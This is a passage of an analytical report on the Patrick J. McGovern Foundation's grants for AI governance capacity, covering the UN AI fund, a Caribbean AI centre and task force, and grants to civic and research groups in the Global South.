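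His options for financing the fund are inventive, but most depend on goodwill. Large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the top rate and $10 trillion at the bottom rate. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But governments such as France's made that charge compulsory, while a company can stop donating whenever its profits fall. He also suggests two options that need rich governments to commit money: bonds that donor countries would repay over many years, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity.

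So far, states have acted on the cheaper recommendations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue by consensus. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and delegations from 163 countries attended the first dialogue in Geneva a few days later. The lack of capacity in poorer countries was a recurring theme at the dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

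The fund has made less progress. Guterres asked for $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and in July the UN office's news page still described the fund as something he was calling for. He is now leaving office after ten years, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking. Some states are also trying other approaches. A new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises developing countries fair access to AI, brings together 29 countries, according to the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Advances Its Voice in Global AI Governance*.

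### Private money in public bodies

McGovern's single grant is tiny compared with the need but large for the UN office that received it. The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, whose steering committee Gill chairs, collects money from governments and foundations for work on AI governance, digital public infrastructure and open-source software. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports $8.6 million in commitments between its launch in 2023 and March 2026, and McGovern's grant equals almost an eighth of that total. The report does not name McGovern among the fund's donors, so the foundation probably paid the UN office by another route.

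Critics of the UN's finances have long worried about this kind of dependence. In *Fit for Whose Purpose?* (2015), Barbara Adams and Jens Martens of the Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors the UN, argued that its growing reliance on voluntary and earmarked money gives donors influence over its priorities. Donors can have this influence without asking for anything improper, because an office that is short of money will start with the projects that have a sponsor and delay the rest.

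The McGovern case fits this worry fairly well. Dhar helped write recommendations for AI capacity centres and for a UN office on AI, and within about a year his foundation was paying a UN office to design AI centres. Gill, who runs that office and had served with Dhar on the advisory body, praised the foundation in its 2025 press release. Dhar has also promoted the results. In his TIME article *The U.N.’s AI Turning Point*, he celebrated the new panel and dialogue as a rare case of 193 countries acting together.

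The foundation's grantees take part in the same discussion. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), five writers from CAIDP argued in November that the choice of the next Secretary-General is critical for AI. The figures for countries without a strategy come from a Stanford institute that received $1.5 million from the foundation in 2023. There is no sign that money affected the count or the article. But a diplomat who hears the same case from a UN official, a foundation president and a civic group may think they are independent of one another, although one donor connects them all.

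The main reply is that governments asked for this money and have not supplied enough of their own. In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation adopted in September 2024, governments called for more investment in AI capacity, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the future of AI cannot be left to "the whims of a few billionaires" (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026), but he also asked philanthropies, along with governments, to provide the fund's core money.

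Dhar's role was also limited. He was one of 39 members, all serving in a personal capacity, and the final report reflected a majority view. The advisory body thanked 14 donors, including another foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the McGovern Foundation.

The foundation announced in 2024 that it had supported the Global Digital Compact, which asks philanthropies for money. It did not say what the support was, and the compact does not appear in its list of grants for that year. It seems unlikely that one foundation was responsible for the request, since 193 governments negotiated the text and most of them would prefer that others provide the funding.

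On balance, the UN office was right to take the grant. If it had refused, Lesotho would probably have had less help, with no government stepping in to replace the grant. But the terms should be much clearer, and the UN already has rules the office could borrow. The General Assembly wants donations to the scientific panel and the dialogue made public. Outside partners in the Digital Cooperation Fund's projects pay for their own work and get no vote on how the fund spends its money. For the McGovern grant, the office could publish the agreement, name the people who choose which countries go first, and let outside experts review the blueprint.

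Companies with something to sell are a bigger worry than a foundation. At the blueprint's launch, the marketing chief of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, spoke and a Microsoft data centre director moderated the panel. Lesotho's first question is where to get computing power, which both companies sell. Guterres wanted the global fund to hear from smaller donors and civil society "without undue preponderance of commercial interests", and the same rule would suit the blueprint. A government with few technical staff needs advice from someone other than the bidders about what to ask a supplier, what a fair price is and how to get out of a contract.

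## Support for governments and civil society in the Global South

Ministries that want advice from someone other than a supplier can ask the foundation's staff or the international research groups, local lawyers and campaigners it supports. From 2023 to 2026 it announced about $4 million for nine organisations that help people write AI rules, use government data or question automated decisions, mostly in the Global South. It also says it advised on the creation of an AI centre in Trinidad and Tobago, although the centre does not appear in its 2024 or 2025 grant lists.

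### The Caribbean centre

The Artificial Intelligence Innovation Centre is part of the University of the West Indies (UWI) at its St. Augustine campus in Trinidad. According to a profile by UWI St. Augustine, it began in 2018 as an unofficial three-person lab that met in the office of engineer Craig Ramlal. The university made it a campus centre in July 2025. By then it was growing towards 56 members, who work on subjects including power grids, cyberattacks and fertiliser.

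The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has not explained what its advice consisted of. The connection most likely began on the UN advisory body on AI, where Dhar and Ramlal served together. Ramlal says his appointment to that body "changed everything" for the lab by bringing it international recognition. But he credits the campus principal, Rose-Marie Belle Antoine, with pushing to turn the lab into a centre, and does not mention the foundation. Dhar gave the feature speech at the centre's launch on 13 December 2025 (UWI St. Augustine, *Unlocking AI*, 2025). The foundation probably helped with the centre's plans and profile, but Ramlal and his colleagues had already spent seven years building the lab.

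They also found the money for the centre. Ramlal told the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that the initial investment went into a supercomputer and staff pay. Each research group must now develop a commercial product or something else that benefits people almost immediately, which helps to keep the centre going. He gave no sums and named no outside donor. This model suits work on fertiliser better than work on policy, because nobody will pay much for advice that a ministry should not buy something. If the foundation wants the centre to work on governance, that work most needs a grant.

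Most of the centre's early work is technical. In late 2025 it ran a contest to build speech recognition for Caribbean accents, which existing systems often fail to recognise. Forty-eight people joined, and entrants trained their models on 28,000 half-minute clips from BBC Caribbean, according to Zindi's *Caribbean Voices AI Hackathon by UWI AI Innovation Centre* (2025). The McGovern Foundation was not among the contest's partners, though it separately gave the Popvox Foundation $100,000 that year for datasets of Caribbean dialects. The campus planned three new postgraduate degrees in AI for September 2026, according to UWI St. Augustine, and the centre is developing a regional AI model that it intends to give away.

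The foundation's clearest route into policy is the Caribbean AI Task Force, which the region's technology ministers set up for one year. Ramlal chaired it and Dhar was a member. The task force's *Final Report* (2026), published in July, recommends that CARICOM, a community of 15 Caribbean states, adopt minimum standards for transparency, risk and public purchasing of AI. It also recommends that governments try AI on routine paperwork before using it for benefits or policing, require vendors to make systems auditable, and check how well those systems work across Caribbean languages and dialects before public bodies deploy them.

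These recommendations resemble Dhar's procurement rules, but they are common enough in AI policy that they may not have come from him. In the task force's survey of existing law, 11 of the 15 states have passed data protection laws, but only three clearly have both a law in force and a commissioner to enforce it. St. Vincent and the Grenadines passed a privacy act in 2003 and never brought it into force. Trinidad and Tobago, which hosts the AI centre, has no functioning regulator under its 2011 act. Caribbean governments can evidently pass laws, but many lack the staff and institutions to carry them out, and another model law would not provide either.

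The task force was also less inclusive than its subject required. Officials, telecoms regulators and company executives, including a vice president of IBM, held most of the seats. A youth network had one seat, but no trade union or human rights group did. The members partly made up for this by drawing on a UNESCO roadmap for the region that involved more than 1,000 people.

The task force says that its interim report helped shape a UN development programme with CARICOM and an AI agenda for small island states from the UN's regional economic commission, but it does not identify what changed. CARICOM still had no collective agreement on AI governance when Ramlal presented the final report, according to UWI St. Augustine's *The UWI & Caribbean Partners Launch Landmark AI Framework* (2026). At the same event, Nigel Cassimire of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union asked for commitments that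 were "time-bound, fundable and measurable". The task force had deliberately left out costs and financing, so ministers can endorse all seven recommendations without committing any money. Paying an economist to estimate what the recommendations would cost would be a cheap and useful next step for the foundation.

The centre is also a working example of the institutions the foundation is paying the UN to write blueprints for. It grew out of an engineering department that already had a determined director, students and a computer. A country without those will find a blueprint much harder to use.

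### AI and justice in three countries

In September 2026 the foundation gave $250,000 to Pathfinders for Peaceful, Just and Inclusive Societies, an initiative at the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Pathfinders will spend six months writing an international framework on AI and justice and then help three national governments adapt it.

The framework is for ministers and senior judges. A minister might have to decide whether courts may use AI to translate testimony or rank cases by urgency, and what happens when the software gets something wrong. Nate Edwards, who leads the project, wants legal systems to provide "access to remedy when harm occurs". Redress is the least developed part of Dhar's own proposals, and this grant could fill that gap. It may also bring the justice sector into AI policy. Pathfinders complains in *Emerging Technology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Justice*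 that the sector has been largely absent from global discussions of AI governance.

Six months from the announcement is mid-March 2027, so the framework is probably still in draft. It is not clear which three governments will take part. *AI in Justice Systems*, a student project for Pathfinders by Lee, Perez and Wang, drew on more than 25 interviews and studied Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom, but as case studies rather than pilots. Pathfinders also works with rich countries, and a pilot in one of them would do little for policy capacity in the Global South. Denmark's UN mission, for example, co-hosted Pathfinders' February 2026 meeting on AI and justice with Costa Rica's, which drew more than 200 people, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *21 Lessons from an Expert Discussion on Artificial Intelligence*.

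The Justice Action Coalition, an alliance of 19 countries and 24 organisations, is helping with the framework and gives the project a ready audience. Funding is a bigger constraint. If the three governments shared the whole grant, each would get about $83,000, and writing the framework will use up some of it. Pathfinders says the work with local consultants will produce a national framework that "prepares countries to pilot specific projects", so the grant could run out before any court has piloted one.

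Dhar justified the grant by saying that justice systems fail to reach more than five billion people. The figure comes from a 2019 report by the Task Force on Justice, an international group of ministers and experts. Of these, 4.5 billion lack such things as legal identity, a formal job or proof that they own their land. A good policy on AI in courts would help some of them, but most need documents first.

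### Tools, data and law

The St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade, a Swiss research group, tracks digital regulation around the world. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave it $193,000 in 2024 to add data from Global Majority countries to CLaiRK, the group's tool for searching and comparing AI rules. In 2025 the foundation gave the group $425,000 for real-time data on new rules across the AI supply chain and to identify gaps between countries' draft regulations and international AI principles.

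It makes sense to fund this database centrally. An official in Maseru who has to define a "high-risk" system can see how a dozen other governments did it, and each additional user costs almost nothing. The comparison with international principles needs more care, because a gap may be an oversight or a deliberate choice. For example, a draft law that treats data as held in common would differ from principles that protect individuals. The database also needs to record whether laws are enforced, because otherwise St. Vincent's unused privacy act would look the same as a working one.

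The Open Data Charter, an international network that promotes open government data, received $320,000 in 2025 to strengthen open data laws for AI development in Global Majority countries. These laws let anyone reuse public records such as maps, crop surveys and bus timetables. They help local start-ups that could never afford to collect the data themselves, but they help large foreign companies at least as much, because those companies have far more computing power to process the data. Ramlal has warned that without strong rules on how others use and share its data, the Caribbean can "lose control over information that should remain ours". A good open data law would therefore also set out which data should stay closed and who decides.

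The University of California, Berkeley, received $500,000 in 2024 to set up a Data Lab in Togo. The grant pays for data science capacity rather than rules, but Togo's experience shows why a government needs both. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its government used machine learning on phone records and satellite images to choose poor people for cash payments. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock of Berkeley and colleagues tested the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). The method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9 to 35 percent more than methods that need a full register of households, which Togo did not have.

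The phone method was a reasonable choice in an emergency, and a lab with Togolese staff could help the government check and improve systems like it. But people the model wrongly excludes also need help from outside the ministry. The lab grant does not cover that help, which is a good reason to fund local civic groups as well.

### Local groups

Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi organisation that works on law and technology, received $250,000 in 2024 and $300,000 in 2025 for its Africa AI Policy Lab. In the foundation's announcement of the 2024 grant, Lawyers Hub's chief executive, Linda Bonyo, said the foundation had helped the group connect with policymakers, companies, civil society and start-ups "to direct national AI policy in the best interest of all". This is a grantee's praise for its donor, and access to policymakers does not show that the group changed policy.

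Kenya launched a national AI strategy in March 2025, three months after Bonyo's remarks. The strategy is the obvious place to look for the lab's influence, and a passage that the lab proposed and the government adopted would be good evidence of it. Bonyo did not mention the strategy or give any such example.

Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group based in Chile, received $250,000 in 2025 to expand its training programme on AI governance across Latin America. The stated purpose does not specify who the trainees are, which matters because they may use the training differently. An official who writes tender documents could apply it within weeks, while an activist might wait years for a consultation but would be more likely to object to a poor purchase by the official.

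Fundación Karisma of Colombia received $200,000 to launch a Latin American coalition on digital welfare governance. Colombia uses its Sisbén system to score households and help decide who qualifies for subsidies, and Karisma had published research on it well before the grant. A regional coalition makes sense because governments borrow one another's methods and often buy from the same suppliers, so a flaw that researchers find in Colombia may also matter in Peru. This grant has the clearest subject of the four local grants and is the closest counterpart in the Global South to Amnesty's work on Danish welfare. It is little more than a quarter the size of Amnesty's 2025 grant.

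The Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet (LAPIN), a Brazilian research group, received $100,000 in 2024 and $250,000 in 2025. The first grant was to bring civil society perspectives, indigenous voices and environmental concerns into "global AI governance discourse". The description of the second omits the word "global" and adds building capacities for inclusive and sustainable governance. This is an improvement if it moves the work from international meetings to the places affected by AI. In the north-eastern state of Ceará, for example, the Anacé people have objected to a planned data centre for TikTok near land they claim, and say nobody properly consulted them.

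Brazil also has a major bill for LAPIN to work on, a broad AI law that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the lower house. The foundation announced its first grant to the group that same month. The US restrictions on lobbying also cover foreign legislatures, so the foundation could not have earmarked money to campaign for the bill. But it can pay for work with indigenous communities on what they want from the law.

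### Does the money support the claim of inclusion?

In the foundation's 2025 announcement, Dhar described communities as "co-creators of how technology shapes everyday life". The foundation's grants fit that description better than they used to, but still not very well.

| Recipient | Base | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | Washington | $1m (2023) | $1m |
| St. Gallen Endowment | Switzerland | $193,000 (2024), $425,000 (2025) | $618,000 |
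| UC Berkeley, for Togo | California | $500,000 (2024) | $500,000 |
| Open Data Charter | International | $320,000 (2025) | $320,000 |
| Pathfinders | New York | $250,000 (2026) | $250,000 |
| **International organisations** | | | **$2.69m** |
| Lawyers Hub | Kenya | $250,000 (2024), $300,000 (2025) | $550,000 |
| LAPIN | Brazil | $100,000 (2024), $250,000 (2025) | $350,000 |
| Derechos Digitales | Chile | $250,000 (2025) | $250,000 |
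| Fundación Karisma | Colombia | $200,000 (2025) | $200,000 |
| **Local and regional groups** | | | **$1.35m** |

The international organisations received twice as much as the local ones, but funding for the local groups has grown. None of the four received a policy grant in 2023. Together they got $350,000 in 2024 and $1.0 million in 2025, when they received more than St. Gallen and the Open Data Charter combined. That was still only about a tenth of the 2025 governance money, and the Aspen Institute alone got $1.25 million.

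In November 2023 Britain, Canada and other partners announced AI4D, an £80 million (then nearly $100 million) collaboration on AI for development. That is about 24 times the total of all the grants in the table. Its aims included helping at least ten countries create sound rules for AI, but it also covers research labs and African languages, so only part of it is comparable. McGovern cannot match that funding, but it can support groups that criticise governments, which is awkward for a programme that needs those governments as partners.

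The case for intermediaries is partly practical. A US private foundation that funds a foreign group must usually either establish that the group is equivalent to a US public charity or monitor the spending and report on it to the tax authorities. A $100,000 grant takes nearly as much paperwork as a $1 million grant, so a foundation with a small staff will be tempted to make one large grant to an organization in Washington. International groups can also spread the cost of a database or a legal framework over many countries.

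But they cannot easily do work that requires a local presence. In 2021 the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law group, persuaded the High Court to stop the rollout of a national digital ID card because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. McGovern's lists do not include Katiba, but the case shows how a local organisation can use an existing law. Katiba could have used a Swiss database to look up what other countries require, but the case still needed an organisation that could go to court in Nairobi.

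By this standard, the Carnegie grant is the hardest to defend. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the think tank $1 million in 2023 to "establish AI governance structures" and encourage AI-driven development in "underserved regions", without naming a region. Governments have to establish such structures, even if a think tank designs them. The grant was as large as the four local groups' combined total for 2025. Carnegie may have used the money well, but the foundation should have said which countries it was for and whether anyone there had asked for the work.

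Funding local groups does not guarantee inclusion either. LAPIN is a policy research group, not an indigenous organisation, so a grant for it to amplify indigenous voices also goes through an intermediary, though a closer one. The arrangement can work if indigenous partners share the budget and help choose the subjects. If LAPIN merely interviews them and writes the paper, it could be accused of "participation-washing", a complaint Sloane and colleagues made about AI developers.

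The foundation should keep paying international groups for things that many countries can reuse, such as St. Gallen's tool. For most other work, it should fund local groups first and let them buy the outside help they need. Lawyers Hub could then pay St. Gallen to compare a Kenyan draft with other countries' laws, and go elsewhere if the comparison was poor.
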